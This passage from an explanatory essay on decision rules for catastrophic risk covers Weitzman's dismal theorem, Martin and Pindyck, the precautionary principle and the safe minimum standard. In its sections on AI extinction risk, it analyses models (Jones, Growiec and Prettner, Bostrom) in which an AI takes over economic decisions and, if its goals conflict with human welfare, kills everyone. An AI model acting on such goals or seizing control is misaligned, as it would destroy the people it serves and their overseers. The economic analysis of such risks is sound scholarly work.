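Break-even analysis assumes that the plausible range of the unknown number lies mostly on one side of the threshold. For the bacterium, the threshold of about 0.23% falls between the two ecologists' answers of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so the calculation shows that their disagreement matters but not who is right. In the Hells Canyon study, by contrast, even the highest published threshold, about $147,000, was less than a sixth of the losses that Krutilla and Cicchetti could price.

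An analyst who knows the threshold may be tempted to choose a range that avoids it, so experts should give their ranges before they see the threshold. A reviewer can also check whether the same experts' earlier ranges included events that later happened. Farber lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including the use of passenger jets as weapons, massive blowouts at deep-water oil rigs, and tsunamis that cause nuclear meltdowns.

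Starr's method assumes that people knew the risks they were taking and could have refused them. One way to check is to see how they responded when they learned more. If workers left or demanded protection once they learned a material was toxic, their earlier exposure was not evidence that they accepted the risk. The analyst should also ask what people would have lost by refusing, and whether those at risk received the benefit. Farmers who use the bacterium would save money, but their neighbours could not keep it out of their own soil.

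Growing use of a technology is weak evidence of consent, because other things change at the same time. In Starr's data, car travel increased as it became safer. Otway and Cohen found that inflation-adjusted disposable income rose about fourfold while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold. Many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

Posner's method assumes that spending follows the risk, so a reviewer should check what happened when the budget changed. If spending on a hazard triples after an accident from which scientists learned nothing new about its frequency or severity, the implied probability also triples, although the hazard is the same. It is also a warning sign if two agencies' budgets imply very different probabilities for the same event when their programmes are about equally effective. An official also cannot defend the current budget with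 a probability calculated from it, because any budget would look justified that way.

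## Expected utility when the loss could be extinction

Under Posner's ratio and the break-even tests, a $100 billion loss counts as exactly a hundred times as bad as a $1 billion loss. That is reasonable while a society can absorb both, but it fails when a loss would take most of what people have, or kill them. Expected utility handles such losses by averaging welfare instead of money. The analyst decides how much welfare each level of consumption provides and chooses a level of welfare to represent extinction. The analyst then weights each outcome by its probability, so someone who refuses to assign probabilities needs a different kind of rule.

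Most of the models below use the same formula for the welfare that a person gets from consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is relative risk aversion, as in the work of Gollier and colleagues. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Marginal utility, the welfare added by one more unit of consumption, is C^(−γ). If γ is 2, an extra dollar adds 100 times as much welfare after someone's consumption has fallen to a tenth of its old level as it did before.

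Measuring small losses in welfare instead of money makes little difference. The soil bacterium's $200 billion of damage is equivalent to $6 billion a year forever at a 3% discount rate, or 0.6% of consumption in a region that consumes $1 trillion a year. With γ equal to 2, that loss counts for only 0.6% more than its money value. A loss of half of all consumption counts for twice its money value, and a loss of 90% counts for ten times as much.

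### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that under expected utility, society's willingness to pay for protection can be unlimited when nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Let consumption today be 1 and future consumption be e^Y, so that Y is the growth in its logarithm. Ignoring impatience, the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one more guaranteed unit in the future is the average of future marginal utility:

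E[e^(−γY)]

Suppose Y has a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s. If people know both numbers, the result is

E[e^(−γY)] = e^(−γm + γ²s²/2)

This is finite, and for ordinary values it is not large. But people have to estimate s from a limited record, which might come from an unusually calm period. Suppose someone knows the average but has to estimate the spread from ten past observations. If the estimate were exactly right, the chance of a shortfall of more than five standard deviations would be about 1 in 3.5 million. Allowing for error in the estimate raises that chance to about 1 in 3,700.

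Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which has a fat tail. Weitzman defines a fat tail as one whose probabilities approach zero more slowly than exponentially. More observations push the fat part of the tail further out but never remove it.

Marginal utility, meanwhile, rises exponentially as Y falls. The value of an extra unit of consumption therefore grows faster than the probability of a disaster shrinks, and its average becomes infinite. The table gives an invented example with γ equal to 2. Both distributions give a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth or less. In the fat-tailed distribution, a loss whose logarithm is twice as large is one-eighth as likely, while in the thin-tailed one the logarithm is normally distributed.

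| Consumption falls to | Marginal utility | Fat-tailed probability | Marginal utility × probability | Thin-tailed probability | Marginal utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.25 | 1 in 3 billion | 0.000003 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 64,000 | 1,563 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

Each product is a lower bound on how much outcomes this bad or worse add to average marginal utility. With the thin tail, an analyst can ignore anything worse than a fall to a hundredth, but with the fat tail, the outcomes they would be most tempted to ignore determine the result.

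To get a finite answer, Weitzman limits how bad the worst outcome can be. The limit depends on how much consumption society would give up to reduce the chance that civilisation or the natural world is destroyed, a number similar to the value of a statistical life. As that number rises, willingness to pay rises without bound. In the example, the tail adds at least 1.25 if consumption can fall no lower than a hundredth of today's level, and at least 1,563 if the limit is a ten-thousandth. No climate record or economic statistic shows which limit is correct.

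Weitzman thought climate change had such a tail. From 22 published studies, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. The standard formula for eventual warming is 1.2/(1 − f), where f measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. Warming also releases carbon from soils and permafrost, which adds 0.067 to f. That raises a warming of 7°C, where f is about 0.83, to 11.5°C, and a warming of 10°C to 22.6°C.

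He rounded these results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The formula shows how ordinary uncertainty can produce a fat tail, since a small error in f makes little difference when f is low but an enormous one when f is close to 1.

### What survives the replies

Nordhaus (2010), the economist who built the DICE climate model, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. If there is a physical limit to the damage, the tail ends and the average is finite. Even without fat tails, assuming risk aversion γ above 1 has a strange consequence. Welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society should give up almost everything to remove even the smallest chance of zero consumption. People do not treat their own deaths this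 way, since they accept a small risk of dying when they drive to work or cross the road.

Pindyck objected to the same assumption in 2011. He argued that marginal utility cannot sensibly be infinite, and that once it has an upper limit, fat tails no longer imply unlimited spending. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, if marginal utility cannot exceed 100, a thin-tailed hazard with a 1-in-100 chance of reducing consumption to a tenth adds at least 1 to average marginal utility. Losses that severe add only about 0.1 for the fat-tailed hazard in the table.

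The infinite value applies to one more unit of consumption that is certain to arrive even in the worst outcome, which few policies can deliver. The amount society would pay to remove the whole risk is a different quantity. In the table's example, that amount approaches all of consumption if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, average welfare and the amount worth paying both stay finite, even though average marginal utility is infinite.

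Weitzman (2009) had already answered Nordhaus's first comments in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its particulars, and those ideas are what survives. The theorem shows that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out extreme outcomes may leave out most of the expected harm, and that its result can depend on a cap the analyst chose for convenience. It does not show that society should spend without limit on climate change or anything else. A reviewer should ask what the cap is and how much the result changes when the cap is changed.

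### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Even when each catastrophe has a finite value, a government cannot simply avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why with a two-period example. Two catastrophes will strike in the second period unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Consumption starts at 1, γ is 2, and there is no discounting.

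If people faced only one catastrophe, they would pay up to 33% of their consumption to prevent it. If they faced two, they would pay up to 40% to prevent either one alone, because they would expect to be poorer and so value each remaining unit of consumption more. Preventing each catastrophe therefore seems worthwhile at a cost of 35%. But people would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because giving up the first 40% makes any further sacrifice more painful.

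With γ equal to 2, welfare is −1/C plus a constant, so Martin and Pindyck can compare the choices by adding −1/C over the two periods. Doing nothing gives −5, preventing one catastrophe gives −4.62, and preventing both gives −4.73. The best choice is to prevent exactly one. Let w₁ be the largest share of consumption people would give up to prevent the first catastrophe, w₁₂ the largest share they would give up to prevent both, and τ₂ the cost of preventing the second. After preventing the first, they should also prevent the second only if

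(w₁₂ − w₁) / (1 − w₁) > τ₂

Here the left side is 0.20/0.60, or 33%, which is less than 35%.

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random, can recur, and each reduce consumption by a random fraction. The benefit and cost of preventing catastrophe i, measured in welfare, are

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1

When γ is above 1, the government should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

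(1 + sum of Bᵢ) / (product of (1 + Kᵢ))

The sum of the benefits and the product of the costs include only the catastrophes prevented. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of the consumption left after earlier projects.

Suppose γ is 2. People would pay up to 50% of consumption to prevent a pandemic, which would cost 35%. They would pay up to a third to prevent either a nuclear war or a severe climate disaster, each of which would cost 15%. The pandemic has a B of 1, and the other two have a B of 0.5 each. Each score in the table is the multiple of current consumption that people would need, with nothing prevented, to be as well off as under that option. A score of 1.30 is as good as 30% more consumption forever.

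| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Pandemic | 1.30 |
| Nuclear war, or climate disaster | 1.28 |
| Pandemic and one of the others | 1.38 |
| All three | 1.41 |
| Nuclear war and climate disaster | 1.45 |

If the government could prevent only one catastrophe, it should choose the pandemic, but the best plan is to prevent the other two and not the pandemic. A government that started with the most valuable project and then considered the others would end up preventing all three, which is better than preventing only the pandemic but worse than the best plan. Martin and Pindyck find the same pattern in an example of their own.

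This matters only when projects, alone or together, take a noticeable share of consumption. A rule costing $40 million a year does not make a country enough poorer to affect its other choices. The method also requires estimates of the probability, size and prevention cost of every catastrophe on the list. Martin and Pindyck looked for these estimates for seven potential catastrophes and called the literature "very limited".

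### Growth against extinction

Advanced AI complicates the choice further, because the action that creates the danger may also make people much richer or extend their lives. Several economists have calculated a break-even probability of extinction, which is the highest risk that these benefits would justify. Their calculations use assumed benefits, whereas a limit based on measured gains would start from what the technology already does.

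Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), models a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

In a simplified case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time, after which consumption stays constant. The planner cares only about welfare after the switch-off. Another year of AI raises all later consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing all future life, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption.

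Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If γ is 1, that ratio rises by 0.1 with each year of growth and reaches ten after 40 years, when the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, when the accumulated chance is 4.4%. Jones writes that when γ is above 1, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable".

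Jones's planner will accept a much greater risk if AI also saves lives by curing diseases. Suppose AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, and people discount future welfare at 1% a year. Welfare from a constant yearly flow rises from 1/0.02 to 1/0.015, or from 50 to about 67. People would accept a one-off 25% risk of extinction in exchange, even if their consumption did not rise. Their risk aversion over consumption does not affect this figure, because both sides of the trade consist of years of life.

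A second paper by Jones, from 2025, is about how much society should pay to reduce AI's existential risk. The value of a statistical life is no guide to risks that large, so the analyst again needs a welfare function.

### How risk aversion changes the answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study an AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main economic decisions. In their baseline, consumption grows by 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one, and the planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies immediately and welfare falls to zero.

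When γ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner accepts the AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the discussion give 0.28%.) When γ is 1, that limit is 45%. When γ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk below 100%, because growth of 30% a year makes the value of success infinite.

The sharp change occurs because, when γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise welfare above 1/(γ − 1). With γ equal to 1.5 and the assumed starting level of consumption, people today already have about 99.5% of the maximum welfare. More consumption can add only the remaining 0.5%, so it cannot justify much risk to what people already have. Raising growth from 5% to 40% a year therefore increases the break-even risk only from 0.11% to 0.30% when γ is 1.5, compared with an increase from 9% to 53% when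 γ is 1.

But the 99.5% also depends on the consumption level at which living is no better than being dead. The formula sets that level at 1, where welfare is zero, and Growiec and Prettner describe it as a subsistence threshold. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times as high. If average consumption were $47,000 a year, the threshold would be one dollar a year. The table shows how their break-even risks would change if consumption today were 100 times the threshold instead.

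| Risk aversion, γ | Published break-even risk | If consumption today is 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 0.54% |

The ranking is the same, but the baseline limit is 22 times as high. An analyst can defend a low tolerance for extinction risk on these grounds, but defending the figure of 0.28% also requires defending the threshold it depends on.

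When γ is 1, reducing the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 69%, because the long future of growth that success would bring counts for more. But the lower rate makes the planner stricter about extinction that is certain and comes later. At 3%, the planner would accept it only if it came at least 42 years after the takeover, and at 1%, at least 85 years after. With γ equal to 1.5, those figures rise to 196 and 613 years.

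In Growiec and Prettner's results, a more patient population would accept a lower risk of immediate extinction when γ is 1.5, although they write that it would accept a higher one. The break-even risk falls from 0.28% at a 3% discount rate to 0.22% at 1% and 0.08% at 0.2%. A patient planner gives most weight to a distant future in which ordinary growth would have made people very rich anyway, so the AI adds less.

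Future generations also enter the model through the discount rate. If the planner adds up everyone's welfare and the population grows by 1% a year, the effective discount rate falls from 3% to 2%. Counting more future people can therefore make the planner accept more or less immediate risk, depending on γ. With no discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and certain extinction at any date is unacceptable.

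Growiec and Prettner also calculate willingness to pay. With γ equal to 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They claim the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even using the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%.

That claim confuses two probabilities. The 10% figure comes from a case in which AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years. In the scenario that Growiec and Prettner construct to match LeCun's estimate, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. In their baseline with γ equal to 1, an overall extinction risk of 0.01% would justify paying at most about 0.2% of consumption a year.

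They conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. As with Posner's ratio, that conclusion depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the danger, but in the model, paying removes the danger completely.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom reaches a much more permissive result by asking what would be best for people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive today will otherwise die, after another 40 years on average. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

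If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. More generally, let h₀ and h₁ be the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of each year of life. The break-even risk is then

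x = 1 − (q₀h₁) / (q₁h₀)

The table gives the risk that Bostrom's formulas imply under other assumptions, for a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% |
| Same, with mild risk aversion over years of life | 93% |
| Same as the first row, with future years discounted at 3% | 44% |
| Discounted at 3%, with each year after success twice as good | 72% |
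| Only 60 years of life after success, undiscounted | 33% |

The 93% figure is based on a γ of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value longer lives. The γ of 1.5 in Growiec and Prettner's baseline describes how people value consumption, so the two are not comparable. If γ for years of life were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad under the same formula, and no risk would be acceptable.

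A choice between now and never also leaves out waiting, so Bostrom adds safety research that gradually reduces the risk. Let r be the continuous rate at which the risk falls and ρ the discount rate. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ + ρ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Without discounting, the best delay is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of 18.6% at launch. If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best delay is only about eight months. Near that level, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least about two percentage points, because roughly one person in forty dies each year. With a 50% starting risk and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 11.3 years and the risk at launch is 15.1%.

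Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He cautions that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could increase the danger.

The most serious objection to Bostrom's model is that it leaves out future generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, and that every year of life counts equally. If success would change nothing for future generations, launching now would add 1,360 years to each living person's life but risk a million years of future human life per person now alive. The break-even risk of extinction falls from 97% to about 0.14%. If superintelligence would also improve future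 lives, that is a reason to build it eventually, but a thousand-year delay would lose only 0.1% of that future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best when future generations count, if the delays made survival more likely.

The surgery comparison also treats the death of everyone as many individual deaths added together, although a patient who dies in surgery leaves a family and a society behind. Growiec and Prettner, who are not writing about his model, note that individuals may accept more risk of their own deaths than humanity should accept of extinction, because other people survive an individual's death and have children. They cite evolutionary research finding that organisms should be more averse to a risk that strikes all of them at once than to the same risk striking each of them independently.

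The decision to launch also differs from a patient's decision for himself because it is made for everyone, and Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then under his formula without discounting it is best for someone with eight years left to launch at a risk of 54%, and for someone with 60 years left to wait until the risk is 13%. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as he suggests policymakers might, would favour earlier dates. That would be hard to justify to a healthy child, who has the most to lose from an early launch.

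### Finding the assumption that sets the answer

A reader can test any of these models by varying one assumption at a time, across the range that reasonable people defend, and recalculating the result. If only one of these changes reverses the decision, the decision depends most on that assumption. The table lists the assumption that matters most in several of the calculations above.

| Calculation | Decisive assumption | Result as first calculated | Result after the change |
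|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example of Weitzman's theorem | Lowest possible consumption: a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of today's | Tail adds at least 1.25 | Tail adds at least 1,563 |
| Martin and Pindyck's two catastrophes | Whether the government has already prevented the other one | Worth up to 40% of consumption | Worth up to 33% |
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | Risk aversion: 1.5 or 1 | 0.28% risk acceptable | 45% risk acceptable |
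| Bostrom's choice between now and never | Who counts: people alive today, or a million years of humanity | 97% risk acceptable | 0.14% risk acceptable |

Estimates of risk aversion come from individuals' choices, none of which put humanity's survival at stake. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether people's willingness to vary their consumption over time is a good guide to the extinction risk humanity should accept. Whether future people count is a moral question. Better forecasts of economic growth would not resolve either issue, and a precise break-even risk can hide that the analyst has already taken a position on both.

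The disagreement matters only if the actual risk lies between the limits. If the chance of extinction were 10%, launching would be better than never launching under Bostrom's undiscounted model and under Growiec and Prettner's model with γ equal to 1, but not under their baseline or the million-year calculation. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, launching would be better under all four, and the main objection would come from a planner with γ equal to 2 and the published threshold for a life worth living.

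## Rules that need no probabilities

A limit on extinction risk is useful only if the regulator can tell whether the actual risk exceeds it. The regulator cannot tell this for the soil bacterium because the two ecologists' estimates are so far apart. Several rules avoid this problem by comparing possible outcomes without considering their probabilities.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a technology pays 100 if it proves benign and loses 1,000 if it proves harmful. Holding it back pays 0 in both cases.

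| Option | Benign | Harmful | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

To apply maximin, the analyst lists the options and the possible states of the world, finds each option's lowest payoff, and chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest. Here that option is to hold back. The statistician Abraham Wald adapted the rule from game theory, in which a cautious player assumes that the opponent will do as much damage as possible. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Wald replaced the opponent with nature.

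Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in each state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. Holding back a benign technology has a regret of 100, and releasing a harmful one has a regret of 1,000, so the rule again picks holding back.

Maximin and minimax regret disagree when the benefit is large enough. If a benign technology yielded a benefit of 2,000, minimax regret would favour release, but maximin would favour holding back however large the benefit. Maximin needs only a ranking of the worst outcomes, but minimax regret requires subtracting one outcome from another, so the harm and the benefit must be measured on the same scale. This is a serious problem when the harm has no price.

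Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, defend cautious rules but acknowledge the common objection that maximin is too pessimistic, since nature isn't trying to hurt anyone. One alternative is to treat every state as equally likely, which gives release an average payoff of −450. But this average depends on how the analyst divides up the states. An analyst who split the benign state into eleven would have twelve equally likely states, and release would average about +8.

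Bishop and Scott give the example of a dam that might cool a river and wipe out a species of fish. If the analyst treats all listed outcomes as equally likely, extinction has a probability of 1/2 when the list contains only extinction and survival, but 1/3 when it contains two ways for the fish to survive. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four conditions for rational choice that avoid this problem. They found that anyone whose choices meet these conditions considers only each option's best and worst outcomes.

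Bishop and Scott take this as evidence that maximin is not irrational. They are correct, but always choosing the option with the best possible outcome also meets the conditions, and that rule favors releasing the technology. A compromise rule gives the worst outcome a weight w and the best outcome a weight 1 − w. It favors release if w is below 1/11, but the four conditions do not determine w.

Maximin also fails if some state is terrible whatever anyone does. Suppose an asteroid might strike, with a payoff of −10,000 for both options. The worst payoffs are now equal, so maximin can't rank the options, even though the asteroid has nothing to do with the technology. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that an analyst may ignore such a state without violating the axioms behind maximin, provided its payoffs are always lower than those in every other state. Minimax regret avoids this problem because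 both options have zero regret if the asteroid strikes.

But adding an option that nobody would choose can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose a crash programme would gain 1,200 if the technology is benign and lose 5,000 if it is harmful. The largest regret is now 1,100 for ordinary release, 1,200 for holding back and 5,000 for the crash programme, so the recommendation switches from holding back to ordinary release. A reviewer should therefore remove any reckless options and check whether the recommendation changes.

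### What the precautionary principle asks for

Officials who want to justify caution usually cite the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares three of them. The weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A regulator who follows it still has to find a measure worth its cost.

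The strong form comes from the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, does not mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. The strictest form bans a potentially harmful activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which no study of the bacterium could show. Kaivanto points out that this standard of proof is higher than "beyond a reasonable doubt".

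Kaivanto applies the weak form to artificial intelligence by comparing the cost of wrongly blocking an innovation with the cost of wrongly allowing it. If the evidence cannot distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, the regulator should block the innovation when wrongly allowing it has the higher expected cost. If the evidence is better, the regulator should wait and monitor in a middle range. Expected costs depend on probabilities, so this version is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to maximin.

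The stricter forms do not allow such comparisons, because they let no benefit outweigh health or the environment. Kaivanto finds the same structure in some versions of a rival "innovation principle", whose supporters say that speculative worries should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. People who hold these two positions have no way to compromise.

*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics often call the precautionary principle too vague to guide decisions. Sunstein's objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) is different and applies even to a precise rule. It becomes clear if we add a state in which only the technology can avert a disaster.

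| Option | Benign | Harmful | Only the technology averts a disaster | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Withholding the bacterium might also end in catastrophe, because a collapse in fertiliser supplies could cause a famine that the bacterium would have prevented. Neither rule then favours release over withholding. A principle that forbids any step that might end in catastrophe forbids both. Sunstein argued that such decisions carry risks on every side, and that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of them.

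Both rules would require holding back if the disaster from holding back were 999 instead of 1,000, and releasing if it were 1,001. Nobody can measure catastrophes that precisely. An analyst could try to break the tie by comparing the next-worst payoffs, but those are both 0. That leaves a comparison between 100 and 0, so the choice between two disasters would depend on the modest benefit of a benign technology.

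### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under conditions he took from John Rawls's work on justice. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and must find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The threats must also be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, says that scholars agree on this last point despite their other disagreements.

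Nobody has reliable probabilities for the states in the two-state table. Holding back guarantees 0, and release could add 100. That gain may be small if people at 0 are comfortable farmers who would earn slightly more, but not if they are hungry and would get food. If the gain is small and a loss of 1,000 would be intolerable, Gardiner's conditions are met and the regulator should hold back.

The conditions for applying Gardiner's principle do not hold in the table with three states. Holding back no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, and people care a great deal about doing better than −1,000. The principle therefore does not apply, which is better than forbidding both options. This answers the charge of incoherence but leaves the regulator without a decision.

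Much then depends on whether the third state belongs in the table. A company that wants approval has a reason to imagine disasters that only its product could prevent, and its opponents have a reason to dismiss them. The regulator should ask both sides for a mechanism, evidence that each step can happen, and an explanation of why nothing else would prevent the harm. The famine scenario would probably fail on the last point if governments could store fertiliser or import food.

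Decision-makers often have partial information about probabilities. Bishop and Scott describe research on people who can give only a range, such as 40% to 60%. A rule similar to maximin picks the option whose lowest average payoff across that range is highest. In the two-state table, if the chance of harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, release averages at least 89, so the rule favours release. If the chance could be as high as 20%, release might average −120, and the rule favours holding back.

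*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes people who focus on bad outcomes because they distrust the probabilities from people who think worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Suppose scientists establish that the chance of harm is 5%, so that the average payoff from release is 45. Someone who was cautious only because the probability was unknown should now release the technology, but someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might still hold it back. The paper argues that extra weight is the better foundation for precaution. If so, missing probabilities matter less to the case for caution than Gardiner's conditions suggest.

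*There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them by strength. That is a reasonable warning against treating maximin as the whole of precaution, but a regulator who has to justify a refusal still needs a test that others can apply.

The philosopher Daniel Steel treats each version of the precautionary principle as a combination of a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and requires the precaution to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that the regulator should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

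In the table with three states, the rule "forbid anything that might cause a loss of 1,000" is inconsistent because it rules out both options. The regulator could instead forbid only options for which field evidence supports a path to such a loss. If ecologists have shown how the bacterium could displace native organisms and the famine is only speculation, this rule permits a ban. If there is good evidence for both disasters, the rule forbids the ban too, and the regulator needs a different precaution. Even a permitted ban would be inefficient if engineers could provide the same protection more cheaply, for example with a strain that dies without a chemical that only farmers supply.

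An analyst can still abuse the standard of evidence by adjusting it until only the unwanted option fails, so the regulator should set the standard before examining the particular threats.

### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in his 1952 book *Resource Conservation*. His rule starts with a resource that people could lose, such as a species or groundwater, instead of a list of possible futures. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, explain that the rule depends on a "critical zone", a range in which further decline could become uneconomic to reverse. The standard is to keep the resource above that zone.

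Because nobody knows exactly where the zone begins, Ciriacy-Wantrup usually preferred to specify practices or conditions instead of quantities. For rivers, he suggested keeping enough dissolved oxygen in the water for fish to live, which avoids pricing the damage from pollution. He also wanted society to meet the standard at the lowest possible cost, so the rule still involves economics.

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, added the condition that now defines the rule, which is that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. To apply it, the analyst identifies what the species needs to survive, finds the cheapest way to provide it, and subtracts any measurable benefits from the cost. Public officials then decide whether the remaining cost is too high.

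Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, examined the case of the California condor, a vulture with only about 50 survivors, whose last major nesting area seemed promising for oil. He estimated that protecting the bird would cost about $3 million a year, mostly in forgone oil development, and thought this estimate was probably too high. Instead of trying to price the condor, he observed that the cost of protecting it was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

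The comparison shows that the country could afford to protect the condor, but not that protection was worth the money. Many other species might each pass the same test, and protecting them all could cost a great deal. Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive to protect because it lived above possible oil fields. Bishop and Scott also report that David Simpson and a colleague, in a scenario with generous assumptions, valued one more species at only about $33,000 for drug research. That figure excludes the value of everything else a species does, but it weakens the presumption that each extinction risks an enormous loss.

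Bishop added his condition because maximin alone is too strict. Under maximin, society would spend $299,999,999 to prevent an extinction that might cost $300 million. He noted that homeowners buy fire insurance when it is cheap but may accept the risk when it is not.

The link with maximin turned out to be weak. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that maximin gives opposite answers in two equally plausible models. Suppose preserving a plant costs $3 million and a disease would cost $300 million. In an "insurance" game, the plant is known to provide a cure, but the disease may never appear. In a "lottery" game, the disease is already here, but the plant may not provide a cure. The table gives payoffs in millions of dollars.

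| Option | Insurance: disease appears | Insurance: no disease | Lottery: plant is a cure | Lottery: no cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | −3 | −3 | −3 | −303 |
| Let it die out | −300 | 0 | −300 | −300 |

In the insurance game, maximin preserves the plant, because losing 3 is better than losing 300. In the lottery game, it lets the plant die out, because losing 300 is better than losing 303. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory cannot justify the safe minimum standard.

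Palmini (1999) disagreed in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*. As Seidl and Tisdell explain, he replaced maximin with minimax regret, which gives the same answer in both games. Here, the largest regret is $3 million for preserving the plant and $297 million for letting it die out. Minimax regret is also less extreme, since it favors preserving the plant only if doing so costs less than $150 million, half the possible loss.

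Seidl and Tisdell reply that someone still has to choose the game and the rule and estimate the possible loss. They think society has to settle the standard through its institutions, because calculation cannot determine which costs are unacceptable. They also take up the economist Ulrich Hampicke's question of whom the costs are unacceptable for. A country may easily afford to protect a forest that its poorest farmers cannot afford to leave alone. Sharing the cost more fairly could make it acceptable without changing the total.

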